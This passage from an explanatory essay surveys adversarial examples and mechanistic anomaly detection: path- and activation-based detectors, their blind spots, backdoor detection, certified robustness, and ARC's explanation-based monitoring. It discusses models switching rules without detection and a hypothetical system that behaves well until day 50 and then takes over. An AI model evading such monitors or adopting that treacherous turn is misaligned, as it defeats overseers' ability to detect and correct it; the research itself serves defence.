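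Even a linear classifier can produce an unfamiliar path. The softmax classifier described earlier computes each digit's score as a weighted sum of pixels. A pixel that is black in every training image of a 7 has a value of zero, so it adds nothing to the score for "7" and never enters the class path. If the pixel's weight is positive, an attacker can raise the score by brightening it. When enough such pixels are brightened, some of their connections can enter the image's path. The path's similarity to the class path then falls below 1, although the formula for "7" is the same for every image.

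Another reason for caution is that the useful evidence comes mostly from the layers closest to the output, where the choice of starting class affects the path most directly. On AlexNet, the AUC for nearly all attacks stopped improving once the path covered the last three layers. On ResNet-50, it levelled off within ten layers of the output.

Gan and colleagues describe a variant in which the path doesn't depend on the network's answer. It works forwards, selecting the most active units in each layer as soon as the network has computed them. They designed it for speed, so that detection could run alongside classification, and they still compared the resulting path with the class path for the predicted label. Forward paths would also allow a fairer comparison between a clean image and its altered version, as would tracing both images' paths back from the same class.

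Later work has moved further from using paths to explain the network's answer. *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses paths with only one neuron per layer. The method starts with a random path, replaces one neuron at a time, and keeps a replacement if the path then detects more anomalies in a sample that includes known adversarial images or other unusual inputs. Several such paths then vote on whether each new image is anomalous.

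This is a reasonable way to build a detector, but the search selects neurons for the same difference it then reports. A network with five layers of 100 neurons has ten billion such paths, and some may separate the two kinds of image even if most do not. The chosen neurons may also contribute little to the network's answer.

### Detecting unusual processing without a path

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, the task of flagging outputs that a model reaches in an unusual way. The aim is to test whether the normal reason for an output still applies. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* distinguishes this task from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. A model may process a strange input normally or an innocent-looking one abnormally.

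In practice, many detectors simply measure whether the model's activations are unusual. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this on image classifiers, and its *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* describes adversarial examples as "relatively easy" to detect with off-the-shelf techniques.

The main technique was the Mahalanobis distance. If h is the list of activations in one layer, μ their average over trusted inputs and C their covariance matrix, the distance is

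√((h − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(h − μ)).

It measures how far an input's activations are from the average, relative to how much trusted inputs usually vary in that direction. If a unit usually stays within 0.1 of its average, a change of 0.4 counts for much more than it would in a unit that often moves by 2.

The detailed results are more mixed than "relatively easy" suggests. EleutherAI found that one detector had an AUC of around 0.8 on an ordinary classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on an adversarially trained one. Another detector, which estimated how changing internal activations would affect the output, did only slightly better than chance on the adversarially trained classifier. Whether adversarial images produce unusual activations therefore depends on the network and on what the detector measures.

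The two-unit network used earlier shows why a statistical difference need not be a difference in mechanism. When both units are on, it answers "yes" if 2x₂ − 1 is positive, although the correct answer is "yes" only if x₂ is above 1. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ both average 1 over the trusted inputs and vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. Both units are then on for almost every trusted input, and the distance computed from their outputs is practically

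√(((x₁ − 1)/0.1)² + ((x₂ − 1)/0.3)²).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Distance | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4), the clean input | 2.0 | no | no |
| (1, 0.6), its adversarial version | 1.3 | **yes** | no |
| (1.6, 1.5), an unusual input | 6.2 | yes | yes |

All three inputs have the same activation pattern, so the network applies the same formula to each. The detector would flag the unusual input because its x₁ is six standard deviations from the average, even though x₁ has no effect on the output while both units are on. By the detector's measure, the adversarial input is more ordinary than the clean one.

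The opposite mistake also happens. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt named one group of characters and to follow a faulty rule when it named another. The detectors had only trusted examples of correct answering and, in the easier version of the task, a batch of unlabelled test examples. In that version, the best average AUC was 0.94 for Mistral 7B but only 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B.

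EleutherAI found that Llama still followed the faulty rule on several tasks where detection was poor. The Mahalanobis detector's performance depended closely on the distance between the two groups' average activations. A model can therefore switch rules without a large shift in its activations, and this kind of detector may miss the switch.

### Comparing responses to small weight changes

Lyons Keenan and colleagues compare how the losses on new and trusted inputs respond to small changes in the trained weights, without using activations. They make 2,000 changes in succession. Each combines a step that lowers the loss on a separate set of ordinary images, a pull back towards the trained weights, and random noise. They record the loss on every image after each change and discard the first 250 readings. The correlation between two images' remaining readings measures how similarly the network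 handles them.

The tests on adversarial examples used the version that processes a batch of images at once. It places the images on a map so that images with strongly correlated losses lie close together, then scores each test image by its average distance from the ten nearest trusted images. The results below are for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | AUC |
|---|---|
| PGD | 0.982 |
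| AutoAttack | 0.972 |
| Square Attack | 0.888 |
| FGSM | 0.880 |

Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe their evidence on adversarial examples as preliminary. Checking images in batches may also make detection easier, because adversarial images that resemble one another can form their own group, far from the trusted images. A single adversarial image among ordinary ones would not get that extra separation, and the researchers gave no adversarial AUC for the version that checks images one at a time.

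Changing the constant in the score for a class, such as "deer", affects the loss on every image given that label, however the network reached it. To stop this from making images look alike, the researchers ignore direct correlations between images with the same predicted class when they draw the map. The changed label alone is therefore a less plausible explanation for the high scores than for the differences between effective paths.

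But a low correlation still does not prove that the network used a different formula. In logistic regression, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a multiple of the input itself. For two inputs x and x′ with the same predicted class, the correlation is therefore approximately

xᵀΣx′ / √((xᵀΣx)(x′ᵀΣx′)),

where Σ describes the spread of the weight changes. It depends on how similar the inputs are, with some directions counting more than others. The directions that count most are those in which changing the weights has little effect on the trusted loss. In logistic regression, these are the directions in which trusted inputs are all close to zero.

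Suppose the second coordinate counts 100 times as much as the first. A clean input of (1, 0) and an altered one of (1, 0.2) then have a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.98 if both coordinates counted equally. The classifier applies the same formula to both inputs, but a small change in a direction in which ordinary inputs hardly vary makes them look very different.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical reason why their method should detect backdoors, which an attacker plants during training. A backdoor must leave performance on ordinary inputs intact, so it should depend mostly on directions in the weights that ordinary inputs hardly use. In a small digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, it took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared length of the gradients for clean images and 1,605 for images that triggered a backdoor.

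This argument does not apply directly to adversarial examples, because nobody has planted a separate mechanism. If an attack exploits non-robust features, it uses parts of the network that also help classify ordinary images, so changing the relevant weights should affect both the attack and ordinary classification. The high AUC for PGD is some evidence against complete overlap, but it is compatible with partial overlap, since an altered cat image can activate deer detectors while differing from real deer images in many other ways.

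Which attack is hardest to detect also depends on the detection method. FGSM was the hardest for Lyons Keenan and colleagues to detect, and Gorton and Lewis found that FGSM images activated about as many sparse autoencoder features as clean ones. Qiu and colleagues had the most difficulty detecting a many-step variant of FGSM. The studies used different networks, images and attack settings, but their results give no reason to think that all these methods detect the same sign of abnormal processing.

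### What a high AUC leaves undetected

A high AUC can make a detector seem better than it is. The next table estimates how many adversarial images a detector would miss if its threshold wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images. The figures are only a guide because they are based on scores that follow bell curves of equal width for both kinds of image, and real scores may not.

| AUC | Adversarial images missed |
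|---|---|
| 0.80 | 68% |
| 0.85 | 57% |
| 0.89 | 46% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.98 | 10% |

Under this assumption, the path detector would miss about half of the adversarial photographs on ResNet-50, and even in the best result for PGD it would miss roughly one image in ten. Detectors generally do worse against attackers who take them into account, and EleutherAI did not test its detector against such attackers.

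The network misclassifies each missed image through processing that the detector cannot distinguish from normal at the chosen threshold. A more sensitive detector might still find a difference, so a miss does not prove that the mechanism is the same.

### Which notions of sameness the results test

Qiu and colleagues studied effective paths, and their results count against the claim that an image altered so that the network classifies it as a deer takes the same path as a real deer. EleutherAI studied activation values, which are often unusual for adversarial images on an ordinary classifier. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested whether two outputs depend on the weights in similar ways, and found that outputs for adversarial images usually depend on them differently from outputs for trusted images.

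These experiments don't rule out the possibility that the network applies the same formula to ordinary and adversarial images, because a linear classifier can produce all three kinds of difference while computing every score in the same way. They also don't compare the circuits used for the two kinds of image. If a circuit extracted from ordinary images also reproduced the network's wrong answers on adversarial ones, that circuit would be enough to produce both the right answers and the errors, even if a detector flagged every adversarial image.

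## Inputs with the same internal state and different correct answers

The detectors described above look for images that a network processes in an unusual way. An attacker can respond by searching for an altered image whose activations match those of an ordinary one. If two inputs produce identical activations in one layer, as in the two-unit network, the network must give them the same output, even if that output is correct for only one of them.

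In large networks, attackers can usually make two inputs' activations close but not identical. Whether that guarantees the same answer depends on the margin between the score and the value at which the answer changes. For example, if the margin is 1 and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between internal states, every state within 0.5 of the original gets the same answer.

### Imitating an unrelated photograph

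Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started with pairs of photographs from different classes. They altered one, the source, to imitate the internal state of the other, the guide. If φ(x) is the list of activations in a chosen layer, they searched for the image x′ that minimised

‖φ(x′) − φ(guide)‖₂², subject to ‖x′ − source‖∞ < δ.

The budget δ was usually 10 brightness levels out of 255. The altered picture still looked like the source, with no visible trace of the guide. Ilyas and colleagues later built their robustified training images by matching activations in a similar way, but without a budget.

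Most of the tests used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The researchers matched its second-to-last layer, which has 4,096 units, for 100 random pairs. The network gave the altered image the guide's label 95% of the time and never gave it the source's label, although the search did not use labels.

The table shows how much of the original distance between the source's and the guide's internal states remained after the search.

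| Layer matched | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 15 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional layer | 79% | 66% | 57% | 45% |
| Second-to-last layer | 32% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Second-to-last layer, untrained network | 34% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

With δ = 10, the altered image's state in the second-to-last layer was often closer to the guide's than any other image's was. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours. By two statistical tests, the altered image's state was also typical of natural images near the guide. The states of adversarial images made only to get a wrong label did not resemble those of natural images in this way.

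A detector that looked only at the matched layer would therefore have little evidence that the image had been altered. Activations in earlier layers still resembled those for the source image. In the first layer, 78% of the units active for either the source or the altered image were active for both, compared with only 12% in the second-to-last layer. A detector that compared layers might find that earlier and later ones matched different images, but Sabour and colleagues did not test one.

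The last row of the table comes from a network with random weights, chosen so that each layer's weight vectors were perpendicular to one another. It had learned nothing from photographs, yet matching worked just as well. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) cites earlier work by Tatu and colleagues with a similar result for SIFT, an older, hand-designed way of describing images. They made the SIFT descriptions of any two images nearly identical. This kind of attack therefore does not require useful but fragile patterns in the training data.

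Inputs with different correct answers can share an internal state partly because CaffeNet compresses 154,587 input coordinates into 4,096 activations, so many inputs must produce each set of activations. This does not explain why one of those inputs lies so close to an unrelated photograph.

Sabour and colleagues also tested whether linearity could explain the result. They replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image and solved the same problem, but at least 80% of the distance to the guide's state remained. They concluded that linearity may not explain these images. But matching thousands of activations is much harder than pushing one class score above another, so the result does not refute the linear explanation of ordinary adversarial examples. The matching method often needed visible changes on handwritten digits and other low-resolution images.

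### Changing the picture but not the scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, kept a network's output fixed and changed what the picture showed. They built an invertible network, which turns an image with d coordinates into d numbers without losing any information. The classifier uses some of these numbers, zₛ, as its class scores and ignores the rest, zₙ. The researchers took the scores from image A and the ignored numbers from image B, then ran the network backwards:

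x′ = F⁻¹(zₛ(A), zₙ(B)).

The resulting picture looked like B, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities it gave A for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network was reasonably accurate for its time, with an error rate of 29.5% on ordinary photographs, compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50. A gradient search produced approximately the same effect on a standard ResNet that was not built to be invertible.

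A and B have the same scores but different complete internal states, because an invertible network never gives two different images the same complete state. The information that distinguishes A from B is therefore still present. On MNIST, a second classifier that used only the numbers the original classifier ignored misclassified 0.34% of test digits, compared with 0.39% for the original.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough information to predict the label but not for using all the relevant information. One of their examples is the task of telling points on a small sphere from points on a large one. Suppose the spheres have radii of 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions, and a classifier computes a point's length from its first 99 coordinates, answering "large" if the result is above 5.5. Leaving out one coordinate hardly changes the length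 of a typical point, so the classifier is almost never wrong on ordinary data. The point whose coordinates are all 0.1 is on the small sphere. Raising its last coordinate to 9.95 moves it to the large sphere, but the classifier computes exactly the same length as before.

They produced a similar failure by adding to each MNIST training digit a single pixel whose position revealed the digit's class. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of the test digits, which lacked the pixel. To reduce such failures, they added a term to the loss that penalises information about the class in the ignored numbers. This cut the invertible network's error rate on the same test from 57.1% to 34.7%. On ordinary MNIST, it left accuracy almost unchanged, while the error rate of a classifier using only the ignored numbers rose from 0.34% to 27.7%.

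### Too sensitive or too invariant

Jacobsen and colleagues call a network too sensitive if its answer changes when the correct answer does not, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the correct answer changes.

| | Excessive sensitivity | Excessive invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Input | changes slightly | changes slightly or greatly |
| Internal state | changes | may stay nearly the same |
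| Output | changes | stays the same |
| Correct answer | stays the same | changes |

Errors of excessive invariance are not adversarial examples as defined at the start, because the correct answer changes. They are successful attacks under only one of the three definitions that Diochnos and colleagues compare, the error-region definition.

The same wrong answer can be an ordinary adversarial error or an error of excessive invariance, depending on which picture the input is compared with. Suppose Sabour and colleagues' method alters a photograph of a car so that it produces the same internal state in the network as a photograph of a dog. The altered picture is an ordinary adversarial example when compared with the original, because it still shows a car but the network now answers "dog". The answer is an error of excessive invariance when the altered picture is compared with the dog photograph,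 because the network has the same internal state for both although they show different things.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, approached such pictures from the other side. They started with one photograph, such as a goose, and moved it step by step towards another, such as a terrier, while keeping the network confident that it was a goose. If v is the difference between the terrier and the current picture, and g is the gradient of the loss, each step follows

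v − (g·v/‖g‖²)g,

which removes the part of v that would change the loss. A small correction then restores any lost confidence. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the final pictures differed from the target photographs by an average of at most 12 brightness levels in any coordinate. A person would see a terrier, but the network still answered "goose" with high confidence.

In all these experiments, a match in scores or internal states shows that the network treats two inputs alike, but whether it should depends on the task. An altered image of a car may have almost the same internal state as an image of a dog, but the correct answer is still "car".

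### How robustness can cause errors

Training a network to resist one kind of error can make the other worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using the distance between an input and the nearest input with a different correct answer. If a classifier labels the original input correctly and gives the same answer to every input within a larger distance, it must mislabel that neighbour. If it gives the same answer only within a smaller distance, larger changes that do not affect the correct answer may still fool it. A better measure of distance would avoid this tradeoff, but they prove that finding one that works for every input is as hard as the classification task itself.

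The researchers tested this on MNIST, where networks can resist unusually large perturbations. For each of 100 digits, an algorithm slightly shifted and rotated training images of other classes to find a similar one, then blended the digit towards it within the budget. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. With a budget of 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

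One tested classifier had a certificate, a proof that its output stays the same for every input in a stated set. The proof guaranteed the original, correct label for 87% of test digits under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On the automatically altered digits, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the same as guessing. The proof was valid, but some of the changes it covered turned one digit into another.

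The problem also appeared at a smaller budget of 0.3. When people gave an altered digit a new label, an undefended network agreed with that label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. The sample was small, because the algorithm changed people's answers for only 21 of 100 digits. But in a separate comparison of networks trained with different budgets, agreement with people fell as the budget grew.

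Tramèr and colleagues explain that such a network can still do well on ordinary tests by relying on features that are too robust, the opposite of non-robust features. Suppose x₁ is always ½ or −½, and its sign is the correct answer. A second coordinate, x₂, is 1 or −1 and has the same sign as x₁ in 99% of the available data. A classifier that uses only x₂ is 99% accurate under any perturbation of up to 0.99, judged by the original labels. But a perturbation just above ½ can reverse the sign of x₁, and so the correct answer, without changing the classifier's output. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8, even under perturbations of 0.4, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

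Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, but networks trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one. Evidence from photographs is mixed. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured confidence in the original class over triangles formed by a photograph and two of their altered pictures. Average confidence was 0.56 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.83 for an adversarially trained one, which suggests that the trained network was more invariant. For a vision transformer, however, average confidence fell from 0.68 to 0.59 with adversarial training.

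Adversarial training seems to have the opposite effect on internal states. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) that people can approximately reconstruct an image from a robust network's activations. Tramèr and colleagues note that this makes it hard to find two inputs with similar activations but different correct answers. The findings are compatible because a network can represent two digits differently and still give them the same label.

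### Matches that people cannot recognise

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with random noise and changed it until its activations in one layer of a network closely matched those of a natural image. People then chose which of 16 categories the result belonged to. For ten standard image classifiers, people could often recognise images matched in early layers, but did little better than chance on those matched in the last layers. The networks classified the late-layer matches as accurately as the originals. The results were similar for speech-recognition networks and for image networks trained without labels.

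Adversarial training made the matched images easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than natural images. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, how well a network resisted attacks did not significantly predict how recognisable its matched images were.

Much of the mismatch seems specific to each network, since other networks also struggled with the images that people could not recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, finding that images matched to the late layers of a single network remained unrecognisable, but that matching several networks at once could produce natural-looking, recognisable images. A match across several networks is therefore better evidence that two images share visible content than a match in one network.

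The result also depends on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares these images with others found by a search that does not use gradients. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised the gradient-free images far more often, even though those images were further from the original photographs. Unrecognisable matches are therefore examples of what a network can confuse, but they are not typical of all the inputs it treats alike.

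### Exact matches in language models

In most language models, requiring two different prompts to produce exactly the same internal state is too strict to be useful. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) analyzed models that predict each piece of text from the text before it. They proved that, with probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts produce different activations at the last position, even after training. The proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. They also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no exact matches.

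Anyone comparing internal states in such a model must therefore decide how close two states have to be to count as the same. The theorem gives no minimum distance between the states of different prompts. Even when two prompts have different correct answers, the difference between their states may have almost no effect on the output, like the numbers that Jacobsen and colleagues' classifier did not use.

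## The inference from a familiar mechanism to a safe output

Trusting an output because a familiar mechanism produced it means relying on an argument with two premises:

1. Mechanism M gave acceptable outputs on the inputs that evaluators tested.
2. M handles this new input.

The inference is that if a familiar mechanism has produced acceptable outputs before, its new output will be acceptable too. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described this inference in an interview with Daniel Filan about mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers record the kinds of reasoning a system uses on inputs where they can check the results. If the system reasons in the same ways elsewhere, Xu said, "hopefully, you have some sort of guarantee" about its behaviour there.

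The conclusion doesn't follow without a third premise, that M gives acceptable outputs for every input it might handle. For example, an electronic adder that keeps only the last eight binary digits of its result is right for every sum up to 255, so it could pass any number of tests with small numbers. But given 200 and 100, it outputs 44 (300 − 256), even though every component works as it did in the tests. The two-unit network fails in the same way, since its formula 2x₂ − 1 is right for (1, 0.4) and (1, 1.5) but wrong for (1, 0.6).

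Xu also used the example of a system that has learned to add. If it is given larger numbers than were in its training data but applies the same algorithm, a monitor should not raise an alarm. That is sensible only if the algorithm also works for those numbers.

### What each notion of sameness guarantees

The broader the definition of M, the more new inputs it covers and the more the third premise has to rule out.

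| What the new input shares with a tested one | New inputs covered | What follows about the output |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All | Nothing |
| Circuit | Those on which the circuit reproduces the network's output | The circuit gives the network's answer, right or wrong |
| Effective path | Those with the same label and the same main contributions | The label is the same, because the path starts from it |
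| Activation pattern | Those with the same units on and off | The same formula applies, but the label can change |
| Activation values in one layer | Almost none | The output is the same |

The last row rarely applies to a large network, because hardly any new input will match a tested one exactly.

Filan raised a similar problem for broad descriptions of an AI system's reasoning. Suppose a system follows the rule "behave well until day 50, then take over". Under that description, its reasoning on day 50 is the same as on every earlier day.

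Even a guarantee that the output stays the same may not be enough to show that it stays acceptable. It is enough for a controller that must never open a valve by more than 80%, because that limit is the same for every input. But an image label is acceptable only if it fits the picture, and two inputs with equal activations can have different correct labels. For a classifier, the guarantee is therefore enough only if the correct label also stays the same for every input it covers.

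### Margins and Lipschitz bounds

By the earlier calculation for a linear score w·x + b, a perturbation of size r in the max norm can't take the score past zero until r reaches

|w·x + b| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

At (1, 0.4), the two-unit network's score is −0.2 and the weights in its formula are 0 and 2, so no perturbation with a max norm below 0.1 can change the answer. The same calculation shows that hidden unit h₁ can switch off at a distance of 1.4/2 = 0.7 and h₂ at 1.6/2 = 0.8. All inputs within 0.7 therefore lie in the same linear region, but the network's "no" is guaranteed only within 0.1. Between those distances, an attacker can reverse the answer without switching either unit off.

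Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, turned this calculation into a guarantee for ReLU networks of any depth. They calculate two distances from an input:

- d_D, the distance at which the formula in force at the input would change the answer, and
- d_B, the distance to the edge of the linear region.

If d_D is no larger than d_B, then d_D is exactly the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. Otherwise, the method guarantees only that the answer cannot change within d_B. At (1, 1.5), d_D is 1, but a change of 0.25 can switch off h₂, so the method guarantees the "yes" only within 0.25.

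A Lipschitz bound can give a guarantee that extends across regions. It is a number K that limits how fast the score f can change anywhere:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖.

If the score is m away from the value at which the answer changes, no perturbation smaller than m/K can change the answer. In the two-unit network, the absolute slopes add up to at most 2 in every region, so K is 2 for the max norm. The guaranteed distance is then 0.1 at (1, 0.4), as before, and 1 at (1, 1.5), four times what the region-based method gives.

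Finding the smallest valid K is hard for a large network. A simpler method is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. In the two-unit network, a perturbation of size r can change each unit's total by up to 2r, and the output can change by up to twice the larger of the two unit changes. Multiplying gives K = 4, which halves the guaranteed distance. This bound is too high because no single perturbation can raise h₁ by 2r and lower h₂ by 2r. Such overestimates can multiply with depth. If each of ten layers unnecessarily doubled the bound, the final bound would be about a thousand times too high.

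The guarantee at (1, 1.5) ensures that the network's answer is constant, but not that it is correct. The network answers "yes" everywhere within a distance of 1, but lowering x₂ by 0.5 changes the correct answer to "no", so the certified answer can be trusted only within a distance of 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues' certified digit classifier failed in this way, keeping its original label after people had agreed on a new one.

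### Training networks so that guarantees are possible

Ordinary networks rarely allow useful guarantees of this kind because their linear regions are so small. Croce and colleagues therefore added a penalty during training that pushes both boundaries away from each training image:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d̄_D/γ_D).

Here γ_B and γ_D are the target distances. The bar over d_D means that the distance counts as negative if the network misclassifies the image, so moving the boundary farther from that image never lowers the penalty. The penalty therefore depends on the correct answers, which come from the training labels.

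The researchers compared ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and adversarial training with the new penalty. For small convolutional networks, they used attacks to find a lower bound on the worst-case error rate on the test images, and proofs to find an upper bound. The max-norm budgets were 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Images and training | Error without attack | Errors demonstrated | Errors not ruled out |
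|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.91% | 74.0% | 100% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.82% | 3.0% | 100% |
| MNIST, adversarial with penalty | 1.19% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 24.63% | 91.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 27.04% | 52.5% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with penalty | 35.38% | 47.9% | 54.2% |

The adversarially trained digit network may well be as robust as the attacks suggest, but the proof methods could not confirm this for a single digit. With the penalty, they could determine in every case whether the network was robust. The penalty lowered accuracy slightly on ordinary digits and much more on CIFAR-10 photographs.

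Another experiment separated the effect of larger regions from that of larger margins. For a digit network with one hidden layer, training that rewarded only larger margins gave an average guaranteed distance of 0.35 in the Euclidean norm. Adding the reward for larger regions raised it to 0.69, but a strong attack needed an average perturbation of 1.69 in both networks. Larger regions made robustness easier to prove, but there was no sign in this case that they made the network harder to attack.

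For some inputs, the method finds the smallest successful perturbation exactly. In a network with one hidden layer trained with the penalty, it did so for 99.97% of test images of German traffic signs, compared with 1.12% after ordinary training. In a convolutional network, it did so for none, with or without the penalty.

These exact results also show that relying on an attack can make an image seem safer than it is. On 18.5% of the traffic-sign images, a leading attack found a perturbation at least 10% longer than necessary, and in the worst case it was 235% longer.

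### Circuits with guarantees

To prove that a circuit matches the full network between sampled images as well as on them, Hadad and colleagues require that for every input z in a continuous set,

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ,

where f_G gives the full network's scores, f_C the circuit's scores, and δ is a chosen tolerance. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, then checks that their scores never differ by more than δ anywhere in the set. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove agreement.

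The resulting circuits were more reliable than those found by sampling, but each took an average of 3 to 50 minutes to find, depending on the dataset. Sampling took less than a third of a second.

Hadad and colleagues also tested whether a circuit still matches the network when the components outside it vary. Of the circuits found by holding those components at zero or at their average values, only 33% to 63% still matched when the outside components could take any values that inputs in the chosen set produce. The researchers could again find circuits that provably passed, though each took up to 90 minutes on average.

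A proof of agreement transfers guarantees from the circuit to the network. Each score can differ between the two by at most δ, so the gap between two scores can differ by at most 2δ. If one class leads by more than 2δ in the circuit's scores throughout the set, the network must also choose that class throughout. If that class is wrong, the network is wrong too. The proof establishes that the circuit accounts for the network's behaviour in that neighbourhood, whether or not the answer is correct. Anyone who only wants to know whether the answer is constant could run a verifier on the full network directly.

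The experiments used small vision networks from a verification competition, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) covers larger models, including ResNet-101 and GPT-2 small, but gives a different guarantee, that a circuit stays the same when someone adds, removes or replaces a few of the examples used to find it.

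They repeatedly delete a random part of the example set, run an existing circuit-finding method on what remains, and count how often each component appears. A component enters the certified circuit if it appears with probability above a threshold τ. If each example has probability p of deletion, the decision holds for up to

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

changes to the examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. The probabilities come from random trials, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence rather than with certainty.

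The method removed components that reflected chance features of the examples, such as a neuron that responded to birds in a circuit for recognising African crocodiles. The certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate and had up to 80% fewer components. This is useful evidence that they capture the intended concept, but Anani and colleagues measured the accuracy rather than proving it. A circuit can stay the same under every permitted change to the examples and still give a wrong answer when an attacker alters a photograph.

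### Explaining why outputs are normally good

ARC proposes that developers find an explanation of why a complex model's outputs are normally good, then check whether that explanation still applies to a new output. It does not expect anyone to prove that the model behaves well on every input.

ARC's main example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show. In the trusted data, the cameras show a diamond in a vault because the diamond is there. On a new input, the model again predicts a picture of the diamond, but this time because someone will tamper with the cameras. ARC hopes to detect that the usual explanation no longer accounts for the prediction.

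An explanation in ARC's sense refers both to the model's weights and to properties of the trusted inputs, so it can include facts that happened to hold during testing. An explanation of why the eight-bit adder succeeded would have to include the fact that no tested sum exceeded 255, a condition that 200 + 100 breaks. For the two-unit network, it would have to include the fact that no trusted input had x₂ between 0.5 and 1. The adversarial input (1, 0.6) breaks that condition even though its activation pattern is familiar.

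Xu gave the same answer to Filan's day-50 example. The system checks the date every day, and in testing the date is always before day 50. The explanation of its good behaviour has to include the date being before day 50, so a monitor would raise an alarm on day 50 without having to predict what the system would do. Xu conceded that the same rule could flag a harmless change, such as the first date a system reads in a new year.

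ARC suggests distrusting any reason that could be bad. Suppose the diamond appears on camera because nobody tries to steal it in 90% of the trusted cases, because guards stop a thief in 9.5%, and for some third reason in 0.5%. The developers are confident that bad reasons account for at most 1% of these cases, but don't know which reasons are bad. The third reason accounts for less than 1%, so it might be bad, and the monitor flags any input that depends on it. It doesn't flag inputs that depend only on the first two reasons, because each accounts for more than 1%.

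This approach also flags good outputs that are produced in a new way. If the trusted data contain no attempted thefts, a new defence of the diamond is as unfamiliar as tampering with the cameras. ARC tentatively proposes using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. They normally agree because the diamond's presence causes both readings. That is still the case when a new defence keeps the diamond in place, whereas a thief has to fake each reading separately.

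### Whether the explanation would include the truth

The network normally identifies deer correctly because it raises the deer score when it detects a certain pattern, and photographs with that pattern usually contain a deer. In the earlier example, the attack adds a faint version of the pattern to a photograph of a cat, so the network still raises the deer score even though there is no deer.

If developers ask only why the network answers "deer", they can point to the pattern it detects, and that explanation fits the altered cat perfectly. To distinguish the cat from a real deer, they would have to ask why the answer is normally correct. The explanation would then have to include the link between the pattern and real deer. ARC's definition allows this because the link is a property of the trusted inputs.

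Even if the link is included, it is hard to check. Suppose 95% of photographs with the pattern contain deer. That would remain true however many cat photographs one attacker altered, but the monitor has to determine whether this particular photograph is an exception. To do that, it must determine whether the photograph shows a deer, which was the classifier's original task.

ARC's method of leaving out rare reasons would not help here either. If the faint pattern accounts for much more than 1% of the correct "deer" answers, every set of reasons that covers 99% of them must include it. The monitor would then treat the pattern as a normal reason for answering "deer".

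The two-sensor idea is more promising. In ordinary photographs, the faint pattern and the visible shape of a deer occur together because a deer causes both. The altered cat photo has the pattern without the shape. If the network also detects shapes, a monitor could detect that the two signals no longer share a cause. But a network that relies almost entirely on fragile patterns may have no second signal to compare with the first.

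Bugs should be easier for such a monitor to detect. For the networks that Melamed and colleagues analysed, an explanation of normal accuracy would have to include the claim that the weights left at their random starting values contribute nothing on trusted inputs. The attack makes them contribute, so the explanation fails, much as the date makes the explanation fail in the day-50 example.

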